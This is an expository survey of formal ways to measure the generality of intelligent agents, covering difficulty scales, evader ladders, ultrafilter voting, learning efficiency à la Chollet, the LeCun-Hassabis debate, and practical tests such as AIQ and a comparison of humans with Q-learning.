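Program lengths still depend on the reference machine, but this affects capability less than it affects Legg and Hutter's weights. A ten-bit change in program length can change a weight by a factor of about a thousand. If a new machine changes every difficulty by at most ten bits, the capability of a fully general agent also changes by at most ten bits.

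A more serious problem is that real agents already have information that helps with some tasks. *Operationalising the Superficial Alignment Hypothesis via Task Complexity* (2026) studies a related quantity, a version of Kolmogorov complexity for reaching a given performance on a task. Access to a trained model can lower this complexity but never raise it. Suppose a translation task needs a million bits and a puzzle needs 500. If a dictionary cuts the translation task to 100 bits and doesn't help with the puzzle, the translation is harder than the puzzle for an agent without the dictionary but easier for an agent with it. A definition of difficulty that ignores the agents puts tasks in one fixed order, which can be wrong for any particular agent.

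Low generality can therefore mean that the agent is specialised or that the difficulty scale doesn't suit it. The rats' success hardly depended on how many odours they had to remember, which suggests that this number was a poor measure of difficulty for them. The letter series support an independent scale better. Their difficulty was computed only from program length and running time, yet the 48 people had a mean generality of 0.45, so they generally found the series with low computed difficulty easier.

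Two difficulty scales can rank agents differently even if both are independent of the agents. Hernández-Orallo and colleagues compared 419 programs that identify iris species from measurements of the flowers. On one scale, a flower was difficult if many of the ten most similar flowers belonged to other species. On the other, its difficulty was the number of conditions a decision tree needed to classify it. The most capable program was a neural network on the first scale and a linear discriminant on the second. The two scales also gave different results for which program was most general.

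Even if everyone agrees on the order of the tasks, the distances between them affect capability. Suppose a new scale makes levels 6 to 10 twice as wide. The agent that solves levels 1 to 5 still has a capability of 5, but the agent that solves half of every level now has 7.5. If levels 1 to 5 are twice as wide instead, the first agent leads by 10 to 7.5. The weights of tasks within a level also affect capability. If 80% of the tasks at each level are chess problems, an agent that can only play chess scores 0.8 at every level.

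### Ladders of environments

Hibbard (2011), in *Measuring Agent Intelligence via Hierarchies of Environments*, objects that Legg and Hutter's average gives most of the weight to easy environments. The combined weight of all environments above a given complexity shrinks toward zero as that complexity rises. He also objects that the average counts rewards from the first step, before the agent has had time to learn. He instead arranges environments in levels of increasing difficulty and scores an agent by the highest level at which it passes every environment.

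Each environment is an opponent, called an "evader", in a guessing game. At each step, the agent and the evader choose 0 or 1 at the same time. The agent wins the step if the two bits match, and it passes if it wins every step from some point on. In one version of the ladder, level *m* contains every evader with at most *m* internal states.

At level 1, an evader's choice can depend only on the agent's previous guess. There are four such evaders: one always plays 0, one always plays 1, one copies the previous guess and one plays its opposite. The predictor that repeats the last bit it saw passes the first three, but is right only half the time against the fourth, so its score is 0.

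A predictor can pass level 1 by keeping a list of the four evaders, crossing off any that the observed bits contradict, and predicting the next bit of the first one left. With the list in the order above, the predictor makes at most two mistakes against any of them, and none after step 3. The same method works at every level, because each level has only finitely many evaders, but the lists grow quickly. There are about 10²⁷ ways to specify an evader with ten states.

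No finite machine passes every level, because its diagonal environment is an evader at some level. But for every level there is a finite machine that passes it, so the scale has no top and can separate very capable agents. Hibbard compares agents at the same level by how long they take to stop making mistakes against all the evaders at that level. The predictor with the list of four takes three steps.

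An agent that misses a rung gets no credit for the rungs above it. Suppose a predictor passes every evader with up to 50 states, except that it guesses 0 forever if it sees only 1s. It fails against the evader that always plays 1, so its score is 0. On the ten levels of tasks, a ladder gives 5 to the agent that solves all of levels 1 to 5 and 0 to the one that solves half of every level, although they have the same capability. The score guarantees that an agent passes every rung up to that point, which is useful to someone who needs an agent with no simple weaknesses, but it leaves out most of what an uneven agent can do.

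Hibbard suggests a milder rule that would let an agent pass if it wins at least a fixed share of the steps, with that share set above one half. This would allow occasional mistakes within a game, but the predictor that repeats the last bit would still fail level 1.

### Growth rates as a scale

Hibbard's other ladder ranks evaders by computing time. Each level sets a time limit that depends on the number of steps played, and to reach that level an agent must beat every evader that eventually stays within the limit. *Measuring Intelligence and Growth Rate* (Alexander and Hibbard, 2021) separates the idea of ranking agents by how fast the evaders' computing times grow from Hibbard's way of numbering the growth rates. His numbers come from a somewhat arbitrary list of functions, so a one-point difference in score is a poor measure of how much harder the additional evaders are.

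One proposal is to sort predictors into the "big-O" classes familiar to programmers. A predictor belongs to the class O(*n*²) if it beats every evader whose computing time is eventually at most some constant times *n*². These classes have a clear meaning, but a predictor in O(*n*³) is also in O(*n*²), so it has a set of classes instead of a single score.

Another scale uses ordinals, which continue the whole numbers beyond infinity. The first infinite ordinal, ω, comes after every whole number. One such scale assigns 5 to a constant time of 5 steps, ω to a time of *n* steps, ω + 1 to *n* + 1, and ω² to *n*². Each scale stops somewhere, and all predictors beyond that point get the same score.

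Alexander and Hibbard argue that real numbers are not enough to measure how fast functions grow. If *n*, *n*² and *n*³ get the values 1, 2 and 3, and so on, then 2ⁿ needs a value above every whole number, because it outgrows every power of *n*. No real number is that large. They prove that no real-valued measure without an upper limit can rank all functions on the whole numbers by how fast they grow (Theorem 18).

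The theorem is weaker for this purpose than it looks, because evaders' computing times are computable functions. There are only as many computable functions as whole numbers, and a result of Cantor's implies that any collection of that size can be placed in order on the real line, with no upper limit. The values would show little beyond which function grows faster, so ordinals may still be more informative.

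The ladder of computing times also cannot be used in full. Alexander and Hibbard prove that, on any normal model of computing, no program can calculate Hibbard's score for every predictor, or even always determine which of two predictors scores higher. They also accept that an agent may be bad at this game but very intelligent in other ways. An agent on a high rung can predict a wide range of opponents, but this is not direct evidence that it can do anything else.

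### Letting environments vote

Agents can be compared by vote without a difficulty scale. *Intelligence via ultrafilters* (Alexander, 2019) treats each environment as a voter that votes for whichever of two agents earns more reward in it, or for a tie if they earn the same. In the table of four contexts, the generalist beats the specialist by 3 votes to 1, although the specialist has the higher weighted average.

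The size of a win doesn't matter, so the weak all-rounder, with scores of only 0.1, also beats the specialist 3 to 1. Alexander defends this by pointing out that multiplying all of an environment's rewards by 10,000 gives an equivalent environment. Voting therefore removes the need to decide whether 0.4 at chess is worth as much as 0.4 at driving. It also counts a narrow loss the same as a complete failure.

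Majority voting can go round in circles, as it does with these three agents:

| Agent | Context 1 | Context 2 | Context 3 |
|---|---|---|---|
| P | 0.9 | 0.6 | 0.3 |
| Q | 0.3 | 0.9 | 0.6 |
| R | 0.6 | 0.3 | 0.9 |

Q beats P in contexts 2 and 3, P beats R in 1 and 2, and R beats Q in 1 and 3. Each agent loses to another by 2 votes to 1, so none of them comes first.

Kenneth Arrow proved that this kind of trouble is hard to avoid. Suppose a method ranks three or more candidates, respects unanimous preferences, and compares any two candidates only by how the voters rank those two. If there are finitely many voters, one of them must be a dictator whose preference always decides the result. When the voters are environments and the candidates are agents, this means that a single environment decides every comparison. That is a poor way to compare agents because, as Alexander notes, in any one deterministic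 environment, an agent that ignores everything it observes and replays a fixed list of actions can match any other agent.

With infinitely many voters, there are methods without a dictator. They use an ultrafilter, a rule that says which sets of environments are large enough to win. It meets four conditions:

1. The empty set does not win.
2. Adding environments to a winning set leaves it winning.
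3. The environments that two winning sets have in common also form a winning set.
4. For any set, either that set or the set of all other environments wins.

The third condition prevents cycles. If Q beats P on one winning set and P beats R on another, then Q beats R on the environments the two sets share, which also form a winning set. In the example with three contexts, the two majorities share only context 2, so if both were winning sets, context 2 alone would be one too, making it a dictator. In a "free" ultrafilter, no single environment is a winning set, which is possible only if there are infinitely many environments.

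### The price of avoiding cycles

Mathematicians have proved that free ultrafilters exist, but also that nobody can construct a specific one. Alexander therefore presents his comparison as a theoretical tool. *Representation and Invariance in Reinforcement Learning* (2021) uses it as one, to prove results about preserving relative intelligence that its authors could not prove with Legg and Hutter's sum.

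Results in any finite number of environments also have no effect on a comparison that uses a free ultrafilter. If one agent does better in the first trillion environments on the list and another does better in all the rest, the second ranks higher. So no finite series of tests can, on its own, provide any evidence about which agent ranks higher. If one agent does better in all the even-numbered environments and its rival in all the odd-numbered ones, their ranking depends on the choice of ultrafilter. Alexander accepts that different ultrafilters can rank the same agents differently, and suggests that they may measure different kinds of intelligence.

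In return, he can prove some general facts about teams. Suppose a team lets one member act when the first observation is an even number and the other when it is odd. If each member of one team beats the corresponding member of another, the first team also beats the second (Proposition 13). Comparing agents by average score does not guarantee this. Suppose even and odd environments have equal weight, and each member of one team scores 0.4 in the environments where it acts for the team and 1 in the others. Each member averages 0.7, but the team always scores 0.4 and loses to a team whose members score 0.5 everywhere.

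Another of Alexander's theorems shows that a team of this kind always ranks exactly equal to one of its members (Proposition 15). This is a serious problem for anyone who wants to measure generality, because an agent may handle twice the range of situations without ranking any higher. If one member succeeds only in even environments and the other only in odd ones, the team succeeds everywhere. It still ties with one of them, because either the even or the odd environments form a winning set.

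### Counting passes

A simpler method uses a pass mark, like Majumdar's breadth condition, but counts the contexts in which each agent reaches it instead of adding up their weights. The count is a single number, so it cannot produce cycles, but it also depends on the mark:

| Agent | Passes at 0.1 | Passes at 0.3 | Passes at 0.5 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Generalist | 4 | 4 | 0 |
| Lopsided agent | 4 | 2 | 0 |
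| Weak all-rounder | 4 | 0 | 0 |
| Specialist | 1 | 1 | 1 |

A tester can justify a particular pass mark if it matches a real need. For example, a translation that is 40% right may be useless in court but good enough for choosing from a menu. The two uses then need different pass marks, and there is no reason to use either one for a chess test.

Like entropy, votes and passes depend on how the tester divides the contexts. If the tester again splits context A into 12 chess openings, the specialist beats the generalist by 12 votes to 3. At a pass mark of 0.3, the generalist then passes 15 contexts instead of 4, and the specialist passes 12 instead of 1. The tester could give each opening a twelfth of a vote, but this would bring back the weights that voting was supposed to avoid.

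Averaging an agent's number of passes across all pass marks between 0 and 1 removes the need to choose one. In the original four contexts, the generalist then gets 1.6 and the specialist gets 1. These are the sums of their scores, so the method is equivalent to averaging the scores with equal weights.

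## What an agent can do now and what it could learn

Averages, difficulty scales and votes all start from an agent's scores in some set of contexts. Two agents can have the same scores today and very different ones after a month of practice. So "general" can refer to competence (the range of contexts in which an agent already succeeds) or to the capacity to learn (the range in which it could succeed given enough time, memory and data). An interpreter who speaks ten languages but can no longer learn new ones has more competence than a two-year-old but less capacity to learn.

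In *On the Definition of Intelligence*, Ng (2025) calls what an agent can do now its synchronic capability and what it could learn its diachronic capability, after linguists' terms for studying a language at one moment and over time. Ng defines intelligence as the ability to produce new examples of a concept from given ones, which does not require learning. By this definition, a language model with fixed parameters that always answers correctly in some field is intelligent in that field, although Ng considers it incapable of learning. Ng also mentions homing pigeons, which learn in 15 to 30 days to classify slides of breast tissue with up to 95% accuracy, an ability to learn that testing what untrained pigeons can do would not have revealed.

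An agent's way of learning is part of its rule for choosing actions. A model with fixed parameters can still learn in this sense if earlier text in its input changes its later answers. *What General Intelligence Requires* (Bakshi, 2026) cites a 2020 demonstration that a language model with 175 billion parameters could pick up tasks from a few examples. Ng's verdict holds only for what such a model retains after that text is removed.

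Both kinds of generality are then matters of performance in different contexts, such as playing an unfamiliar card game immediately and playing it after twenty hours of practice. Bakshi's working definition of general intelligence, the capacity to "acquire and deploy competencies" in any domain given sufficient time and information, covers both kinds but gives no way to rank an agent that has only one.

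### The case that people are specialised

In late 2025, the AI researcher Yann LeCun said on a podcast that there is no such thing as general intelligence and that human generality is an illusion. His main example, according to The Decoder's *Yann LeCun calls general intelligence "complete BS"*, was that people are bad at chess because they lack the memory to search through the possible moves. In February 2026, LeCun and three co-authors set out the argument more fully.

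In that paper, Goldfeder and colleagues separate two reasons for calling people general. One is that an educated adult can already do many things, such as planning, moving about and reasoning abstractly. The other is that people can specialise in any task, from medicine to plumbing. They object that both arguments judge generality by the human range, so humans are bound to meet the standard. Against the first, they point out that few educated adults can play chess like a grandmaster or compose like Beethoven. Against the second, they cite Magnus Carlsen, perhaps the best human chess player ever, who plays much worse than programs that are not particularly hard to write. They conclude that people adapt very well, but only within tasks that mattered in their evolution.

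Yampolskiy (2021), in *On the Differences between Human and Machine Intelligence*, quotes a more radical example that LeCun gave in 2019. About a million nerve fibres run from each eye to the brain. Suppose a device scrambled their signals in a fixed way, so that each arrived where another fibre's signal normally would. LeCun thinks that even someone who had the device from infancy would never learn to see as well as other people.

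The scrambling loses no information. Neighbouring points in a scene usually have similar brightness, so a program could recover the layout by recording which fibres tend to be active together, although it would have about 500 billion pairs to compare. The brain is wired for the normal layout from the start, which makes ordinary vision quick to learn and, if LeCun is right, scrambled vision impossible to learn. The example depends on a prediction about how a brain would develop, although he calls it a "quasi-mathematical demonstration".

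His counting argument is more mathematical. Goldfeder and colleagues say that people can represent only an infinitesimal fraction of all possible functions. If each of the million fibres is either on or off, there are 2¹⁰⁰⁰⁰⁰⁰ possible inputs, a number with 301,030 digits. The number of possible rules that answer yes or no to every input is 2 to the power of that number. A brain that could store 10¹⁸ bits, which is a generous estimate, would have at most 2 to the power 10¹⁸ states, so it could represent at most that many rules. The limit also applies to learning, because a brain has to store whatever it learns in one of those states.

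The same calculation applies to any machine. A computer with a billion times as much memory would still represent a negligible share of the rules. Nearly all of these rules are patternless tables of answers that nobody would want to learn. The calculation therefore shows that every finite system is specialised relative to the set of all functions. It does not show that people are more specialised than anything else, or that there is any task of practical interest they cannot learn.

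### The case that people are general

Demis Hassabis, the head of Google DeepMind, replied on X in December 2025 that LeCun was confusing general intelligence with universal intelligence. The Decoder quotes him as accepting that any practical, finite system must specialise to some degree in what it is learning. But he argued that a general architecture could in theory learn anything computable with enough time, memory and data. He described the human brain and AI foundation models (large models trained on broad data) as approximate Turing machines, meaning that they could run any program with enough memory.

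Hassabis also pointed out that although Carlsen may not play chess perfectly, people invented chess, science and the 747 with brains that evolved for hunting and gathering. This is a good reply to the claim that human adaptation stays within the tasks that mattered to our ancestors, because aircraft design did not matter to them and people still learned to do it. Carlsen's losses to computers show that people play chess less well than programs do, but people could still be able to learn a very wide range of games.

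How people manage this depends partly on how the brain works. The forum post *The Brain as a Universal Learning Machine* describes an opposing view from evolutionary psychology, on which the mind is a collection of innate programs for particular problems such as recognising faces, finding food and choosing mates. On this view, general learning happens only in certain parts of the mind, if it happens at all. Even one such part might be enough for someone to learn aircraft design.

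### Where the two arguments part

LeCun's argument, as Goldfeder and colleagues develop it, has these premises:

1. A system is general only if it can handle a large share of possible tasks with the time, memory and attention it actually has.
2. People can handle only a minute share of them.

Hassabis's argument has three:

1. An architecture is general if it can learn anything computable, given enough time, memory and data.
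2. Any architecture that can run every program can do this.
3. The brain's architecture can, approximately, run every program.

LeCun's argument starts by holding a person's resources fixed, while Hassabis's starts by letting them grow. François Chollet, the AI researcher whose measure of intelligence is discussed below, lists multiplying ten-digit numbers as a task that requires more working memory than people have. But someone with pencil and paper can do it with 100 single-digit multiplications and some addition. Multiplying two thousand-digit numbers this way takes a million single-digit multiplications, or nearly twelve days without a break at one per second. The person counts as limited if the test allows an hour and no paper, but as capable if it allows a month and a stack of paper. Both conclusions can therefore be true of the same brain.

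Goldfeder and colleagues reply that it is far from obvious that brains are approximately Turing-complete, and that even if they are, this matters little when time and memory are finite. Hassabis's second premise has the further problem that being able to run a program doesn't mean being able to discover it. A new laptop with no software can run any program that fits in its memory, but it learns nothing from data. Legg's version of the diagonal argument shows that for any computable predictor, even one with unlimited time, memory and data, there is a computable sequence it never learns to predict. The premise is therefore false if "learn" means that one computable learning method eventually succeeds on everything computable.

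It is true in a weaker sense, because a person with enough paper can carry out the right program step by step if a teacher supplies it. Much human learning works like this. Most calculus students, for example, do not have to invent calculus. But what someone can learn then depends on what other people have already discovered and can explain.

Neither standard helps much with comparing agents. No finite system meets LeCun's, while the laptop meets the weaker sense of Hassabis's as easily as the person does. Some disputes about current AI also mix the two kinds of generality. Johnson, writing for the University of California, reports that four scholars at its San Diego campus concluded that current language models are already artificial general intelligence by reasonable standards. In 2026, by contrast, LeCun suggested that such models are not intelligent, according to The Decoder's *Deepmind's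 Hassabis sees humanity "in the foothills of the singularity"*. He thinks intelligence shows in solving new problems without prior training, not in accumulated knowledge or skills. Someone who accepts his criterion could agree that a model is competent at thousands of tasks and still deny that it is intelligent.

### General and human-level

Yampolskiy distinguishes artificial general intelligence (AGI) from human-level AI. He imagines a company presenting a new human-level system that can't multiply 317 by 913 or memorise a phone number, and explaining that most people can't either. A system that matched people exactly would have the same limitations, so "human-level" and "general" should not be synonyms.

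His argument that people are not general has two premises:

1. An agent is general only if it can learn anything that another agent can learn.
2. Machines can learn some things that no unaided person can.

To support the second premise, he cites programs that estimate a speaker's face from their voice, recover passwords from the sound of typing, and predict from a photograph of the retina whether someone smokes. It is hard to prove that no person could learn such a skill, so he suggests calculating how long the learning would take. If it would take a person more than 120 years and a computer a few seconds, he counts the skill as one that humans can't learn. For example, a person who memorised one digit every second for 120 years, without sleeping, would know about 3.8 billion digits. No one could therefore memorise a list of 10 billion random digits, though a phone can store it in about 4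 gigabytes.

The first premise sets a standard that no program can meet, because every program has a diagonal sequence that it cannot learn but some other program can. Yampolskiy limits AGI to what an agent can learn efficiently, but the problem remains, because a fast predictor's diagonal sequence takes hardly any longer to compute than its guesses. His argument does show that people are not general in his sense, but the same is true of every machine. His further claim that AGI and superintelligence are the same thing "from definitions" is therefore about a system that nobody could build.

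He suggests that an AI could escape the no-free-lunch theorems by containing many algorithms and choosing among them, but the theorems cover this too, because a method for choosing among algorithms is itself an algorithm. That leaves a comparison between actual agents. Neither dogs nor people have all of the other's abilities, since dogs can detect smells that people can't, and people can learn chess, which dogs can't.

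### Speed of adaptation as the target

Goldfeder and colleagues propose replacing AGI with "superhuman adaptable intelligence". A system has this intelligence if it can adapt to exceed humans at any task humans can do, and can also adapt to useful tasks humans can't do. They measure it by how quickly an agent acquires new skills.

They arrive at this by testing existing definitions against three requirements. A definition should be feasible, it should be consistent, so that anything it calls general is general, and it should let us measure progress towards it. Definitions based on human abilities are inconsistent because people are not general. OpenAI's definition, which requires a system to outperform people at most economically valuable work, does not meet the measurement requirement because the list of tasks keeps growing. Legg and Hutter's definition is not feasible because no finite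 agent can do well in all computable environments.

Legg and Hutter's formula is a scale, but that last verdict treats it as a target. The formula gives every agent a score, and one finite agent can score higher than another even though neither comes near the top. Goldfeder and colleagues also argue that if an agent divides a finite amount of energy among infinitely many tasks, the energy for each approaches zero. But an agent need not divide it equally. It could spend half on one task, a quarter on the next and so on, with the shares shrinking as Legg and Hutter's weights do. Energy spent on one task may also help with others, and Goldfeder and colleagues accept that training on several tasks can improve performance when the tasks share some structure.

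Making adaptation the target avoids the difficulty that a finite agent cannot hold every skill at once. Suppose an agent has room for only two skills at a time but can learn any of a hundred within an hour. It will never have all hundred at once, but anyone who can give an hour's notice can get whichever one they need. Goldfeder and colleagues doubt that a single system asked to fold both proteins and laundry would match a specialist at either, but an adaptable system would not need both skills at the same time.

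Measuring how fast an agent learns is harder than Goldfeder and colleagues suggest, because someone has to decide which new tasks it should learn, and the possible tasks are endless. They say that definitions based on learning have an obvious metric, while those based on performance require an endless list of tests. Outside the human range, they count only tasks with "utility", which they leave undefined because they consider its exact definition largely separate from their argument. But that definition determines which systems qualify, much as the choice of weights determined which agent came first in the table of four contexts.

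Comparing how fast agents learn also requires a target score. An agent that scores 0.6 after a day and never improves may hit a target of 0.5 before its rival, but it will never reach 0.7. The comparison also depends on whether speed is measured by time or by amount of practice. If a program plays a million practice games in an hour and a person needs a thousand games over three months to reach the same strength, the program learns in less time but needs a thousand times as many games.

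### Chollet's measure of learning efficiency

*On the Measure of Intelligence* (Chollet, 2019) defines a system's intelligence as its "skill-acquisition efficiency over a scope of tasks", taking into account its priors, its experience and the difficulty of generalising. ARC Prize, an organisation that runs tests based on Chollet's ideas, explains that developers can raise a system's skill with unlimited prior knowledge or training data, which hides how well the system itself generalises. It therefore defines AGI as a system that matches the learning efficiency of humans.

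The formula has four main ingredients:

- The scope is the set of tasks over which it averages. Each task has a value and a score that counts as sufficient.
- Priors are the information about a task that the system has before it begins.
- Experience is the information about the task that it gains while learning.
- Generalisation difficulty is how much more a solution must contain than what worked best in training.

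Gurevich (2024), in *On a measure of intelligence*, gives the last of these as a ratio. In the notation used here, it is:

generalisation difficulty = *K*(solution | training solution) / *K*(solution)

The solution is the shortest program that reaches the sufficient score in the final test, and the training solution is the shortest program that does as well as possible in training. The vertical bar means "given", so the top line is the length of the shortest program that can produce the solution from the training solution. Suppose the solution is 1,000 bits long. If the final test resembles the training problems, turning the training solution into the solution may take only 50 more bits, for a difficulty of 0.05. If the test contains something very different, it may take 900 bits, for a difficulty of 0.9.

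A system's score rises with the difficulty of the generalisation and falls with the priors and experience it uses. For a single task, a simplified formula that leaves out the task's value divides the difficulty by the sum of the priors and the experience, each measured as a share of the information in the solution. For example, two learners start with a tenth of that information and reach the same skill on a task with a difficulty of 0.5. The first needs another tenth as experience and scores 0.5/(0.1 + 0.1) = 2.5, while the second needs four tenths and scores 0.5/(0.1 + 0.4) = 1. A system whose designers built in the whole solution can also perform the task, but it scores only 0.5/1 = 0.5.

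The measure is not meant to cover every possible task. In passages that Yampolskiy quotes, Chollet places generalisation on a spectrum from robustness within a known set of tasks, through flexibility across related ones, to the full range of human experience. He calls this last level "generality", but says it is general only in a limited sense. A further level, "universality", would cover every task that someone could practically tackle in our universe, but he does not think human intelligence reaches that far. For example, people find it hard to think in four dimensions, and when asked for the longest route through a set of cities instead of the shortest, they do worse than a simple rule of always going to the farthest city next.

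Chollet thinks the goal of AI research depends on whether human intelligence is universal. If it were one instance of a universal method, researchers could try to find that method, perhaps by studying the brain. If it is broad but suited mainly to human concerns, researchers have to choose a scope, and there is no final system to discover. Goldfeder and colleagues, whose definition is closest to his, reply that "general in a limited sense" is a contradiction, but this objection is mostly about the word "general", since Chollet states which tasks he means. They also reject his view that researchers should use human intelligence as the benchmark.

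### What critics say about the formula

Gurevich agrees that acquiring skills efficiently is a sign of intelligence, but finds the formula unconvincing. Chollet proves no theorems with it, and the ratio depends on the reference machine. Suppose the numerator is 1 bit and the denominator is 100, for a difficulty of 0.01. In a language that differs only in making every program a million bits longer, the same task has a difficulty of 1,000,001/1,000,100, which is almost exactly 1, the top of the scale.

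This example combines a very short solution with a very large constant. If two languages differ by at most *c* bits, the ratio changes by at most 2*c* divided by the length of the solution in the second language. If *c* is 1,000 bits and the solution is a million bits long, the change is at most 0.002. The choice of language is therefore a minor problem for tasks with long solutions, though it is a serious one for small puzzles.

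The ratio would still not be measurable if everyone agreed on a language. Gurevich points out that no program can even approximate *K* to within a fixed error. If one could, subtracting the error from its output would give a computable lower bound on *K* that grew without limit, which a known theorem rules out. Compressing the solutions gives an upper bound on each length, but the ratio of two upper bounds can be too high or too low. Gurevich thinks this matters little for Chollet's approach, which uses the theory mainly as inspiration.

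Priors are hard to estimate in practice, particularly those of people. Gurevich mentions psychological research suggesting that humans are born with, or quickly develop, basic systems for representing objects, agents, number and space, and perhaps social partners. A fair comparison between a person and a machine would have to make this knowledge explicit. Chollet's puzzles, the Abstraction and Reasoning Corpus, presuppose only part of it.

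The computer scientist Leslie Valiant raised a different objection when Gurevich asked for his opinion. He accepts that Chollet has a model, but asks what real-world phenomenon it corresponds to. He doubts any model could match "intelligence", because the word covers so much in ordinary use. Ng avoids this problem by treating Chollet's measure as assessing one dimension, separate from how well a system performs. A system can then be highly competent and learn inefficiently, or the reverse.

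### Equal skills and different learning speeds

Suppose two agents each score 0.4 in every context from A to D, like the generalist. One, the fast learner, halves the gap between its score and 1 with every 10 hours of practice. The other, the slow learner, needs 100 hours to do the same. A third agent, the expert, already scores 0.85 in every context but can no longer learn.

| Practice in a context | Fast learner | Slow learner | Expert |
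|---|---|---|---|
| None | 0.40 | 0.40 | 0.85 |
| 20 hours | 0.85 | 0.48 | 0.85 |
| 100 hours | 0.999 | 0.70 | 0.85 |

Without practice, the two learners tie on every performance measure from the earlier sections, whatever the weights. If the contexts allow 20 hours of practice, the fast learner has the higher average and wins every vote. At a pass mark of 0.5, it passes in all four contexts while the slow learner passes in none, so its speed gives it more breadth as well as a higher level. The tester can therefore account for learning speed without a new kind of measure, by including contexts with time to practise.

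To compare the fast learner with the expert, we have to judge how quickly tasks change. If each task lasts 5 hours, the fast learner averages about 0.49 and the expert 0.85. If each lasts 100 hours, the fast learner averages about 0.91, and it scores higher than the expert when tasks last longer than about 57 hours. A hospital that needs a temporary doctor tonight and a university choosing a student could reasonably prefer different agents.

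Chollet's definition would judge the two learners partly by how they reached their present scores. If two systems start with similar knowledge and go through similar experience, the one that ends up with more skill is more intelligent. The fast learner may have reached 0.4 after a few hours and the slow learner after a hundred. But a system that learned efficiently in the past won't necessarily adapt well in the future. The expert might once have been the fastest learner of the three, and when a developer stops training a system, it keeps its skills but loses the process that produced them.

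Learning speed also varies from one context to another. An agent might pick up any board game in an hour but make no progress with languages in a year. Learning speed therefore has a level and a breadth, as competence does, and a tester has to weight the contexts to summarise it. Measuring it takes more tasks than measuring competence, because an agent that has practised a task is no longer new to it. Each further measurement needs tasks that are new to the agent but similar enough to the old ones for the results to be comparable.

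## Applying the measures to real programs and current AI systems

No tester can run an agent in every context, so any score for a real agent comes from a sample. Early attempts drew the sample at random from a mathematically defined class of environments. Most current evaluations use tasks people have picked, which makes the results easier to interpret but ties them to human interests.

### Random programs as environments

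*An Approximation of the Universal Intelligence Measure* (Legg and Veness, 2011) turns Legg and Hutter's formula into a practical test, the Algorithmic Intelligence Quotient (AIQ). To avoid computing Kolmogorov complexity, the test generates each program by choosing symbols at random until an end marker comes up. Any particular long program comes up less often than a particular short one, so the sampling already gives shorter programs more weight, and an unweighted average over the sample estimates the agent's score.

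Legg and Veness use BF, a language with eight instructions, as their reference machine. A BF program can move left or right along a tape, raise or lower the number in the current cell, read, write, and start or end a loop. On each turn, the program receives the agent's recent actions as input. The first symbol it writes sets the reward, between −100 and 100, and the next is the observation. Legg and Veness added an instruction that writes a random symbol. They discard programs that lack a read or a write instruction, and the roughly 10% that take more than 1,000 computing steps in a single turn.

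For example, a program that copies the latest action to its output gives the most reward for the highest-numbered action. Legg and Veness run each program twice, the second time with the sign of every reward reversed, which makes the lowest-numbered action the best. An agent that acts at random averages 0 over the two runs, while one that learns from its rewards can do well in both.

They tested six agents, using 10,000 programs per test for all but the slowest. With that many independent programs, the standard error is at most one point on this scale. After 100,000 steps in each environment, the agents ranked as follows, from lowest to highest:

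1. Random, which scored 0.
2. Freq, which records the average reward for each action and ignores its observations.
3. Q(0), a basic form of Q-learning, which keeps a table of how much reward to expect from each action in each situation.
4. Q(λ), which also passes credit back to earlier actions.
5. HLQ(λ), which adjusts its own learning rate as well.
6. MC-AIXI, an approximation of AIXI that builds a model of its environment and plans ahead.

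In shorter runs all the learning agents scored lower, and MC-AIXI fell in the ranking, apparently because its model takes longer to learn. The long runs ranked the agents in the order Legg and Veness expected. This is a fairly weak check of the measure, since many other tests of learning would probably rank these agents the same way.

The test also gave some evidence about how much the choice of reference machine matters. Legg and Veness changed the number of symbols on the tape from 5 to 2, 10 and 20, and swapped the order of reward and observation, without changing the overall pattern of results. They admit that one machine with minor variations is a single data point. They also point out that a language built around lists would give more weight to environments that can be described briefly using lists.

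Vadinský (2018) repeated the experiments in *Towards General Evaluation of Intelligent Systems*. His results agreed well with the originals for the four simpler learning agents but differed for MC-AIXI. Contrary to the original report, he also found that changing the number of actions had some effect. In a survey that year, *An Overview of Approaches Evaluating Intelligence of Artificial Systems*, he still judged AIQ the most suitable candidate for a practical test of artificial systems.

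AIQ estimates an agent's level, so it measures little of the agent's breadth. Almost 40% of the programs that pass the filters have ten symbols or fewer, and an agent can earn much of its score on these. But Legg and Veness found many of the environments incomprehensible once programs reached about 30 symbols, and it is hard to say what success in them would mean.

### A test that adapts to the agent

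AIQ gives every agent the same distribution of environments, so it wastes time on environments that are far too easy or too hard for the agent. *Measuring universal intelligence* (Hernández-Orallo and Dowe, 2010) had already proposed an "anytime" test that adjusts to the agent and gives a rough score whenever the tester stops it. The test never repeats an environment, and it starts with the simplest ones and a time slot of perhaps a microsecond. Rewards raise the complexity of the next environment and penalties lower it, while the time slots grow until they suit the agent's speed.

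The test excludes environments that cannot be used to tell agents apart. At every point, the agent must be able to affect its reward within a set number of actions. This rules out the example of the two doors to heaven and hell, because nothing the agent does after the first choice affects its reward. Environments must also be balanced, meaning that random actions earn 0 on average. The measure of complexity adds the logarithm of the environment's slowest response time to the length of its program, and limits the number of steps so that a computer can calculate the complexity.

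An agent could try to exploit the scoring by acting until it gets a lucky reward and then stopping. To prevent this, Hernández-Orallo and Dowe count fewer of its actions the longer it stays idle. If it takes ten actions in the first 30 seconds of a minute and then stops, only the first five count. An agent could also try to do well on easy environments, fail very slightly on a harder one, and return to the easy ones. The test therefore lowers the complexity in proportion to the penalty, so an agent can return to much easier environments only by accepting large penalties that lower its score.

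### Twenty people and a table of values

In *Comparing humans and AI agents*, Insa-Cabrera, Dowe and colleagues (2011) compared people with Q-learning on a simplified version of this test, without the adaptation. Each environment was a board of three to nine cells. Two figures, called Good and Evil, moved around it in the same repeating pattern, leaving rewards and penalties in the cells they visited. Players could see the whole board but had to work out which figure was which. Twenty staff and doctoral students from a university department each made 350 moves in total across seven boards. Q-learning played the same boards.

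On a scale from −1 to 1, Q-learning averaged 0.259 and the people averaged 0.237, a difference that was not statistically significant. The published statistics are compatible with anything from a lead of about 0.09 for Q-learning to a lead of about 0.05 for people. A large human lead on these boards is therefore unlikely, though the experiment doesn't prove that the two are equally good.

Q-learning had some advantage over the people, who had no practice before the task. The researchers chose its two settings from 400 combinations, after trying each combination in 1,000 sessions on similar boards. But people could use what they learned on one board on the next, whereas Q-learning started afresh each time.

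Doing well on the boards also took little more than finding Good and following it. *Analysis of first prototype universal intelligence tests* (Insa Cabrera, 2011) reports longer trials without people. On one eight-cell board, a fixed rule for following Good averaged about 0.5 over 10,000 moves. Q-learning eventually reached about 0.63, and a program that could see the figures' next moves reached about 0.83.

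In another trial, he put four programs on the board together without making them share rewards. The rule for following Good did as well as before, but Q-learning did worse because its table now had to cover the positions of the other programs too. With nine cells, three figures can be arranged in 729 ways and six in 531,441. A person might quickly notice that the extra figures don't matter, but nobody tested people in this setting.

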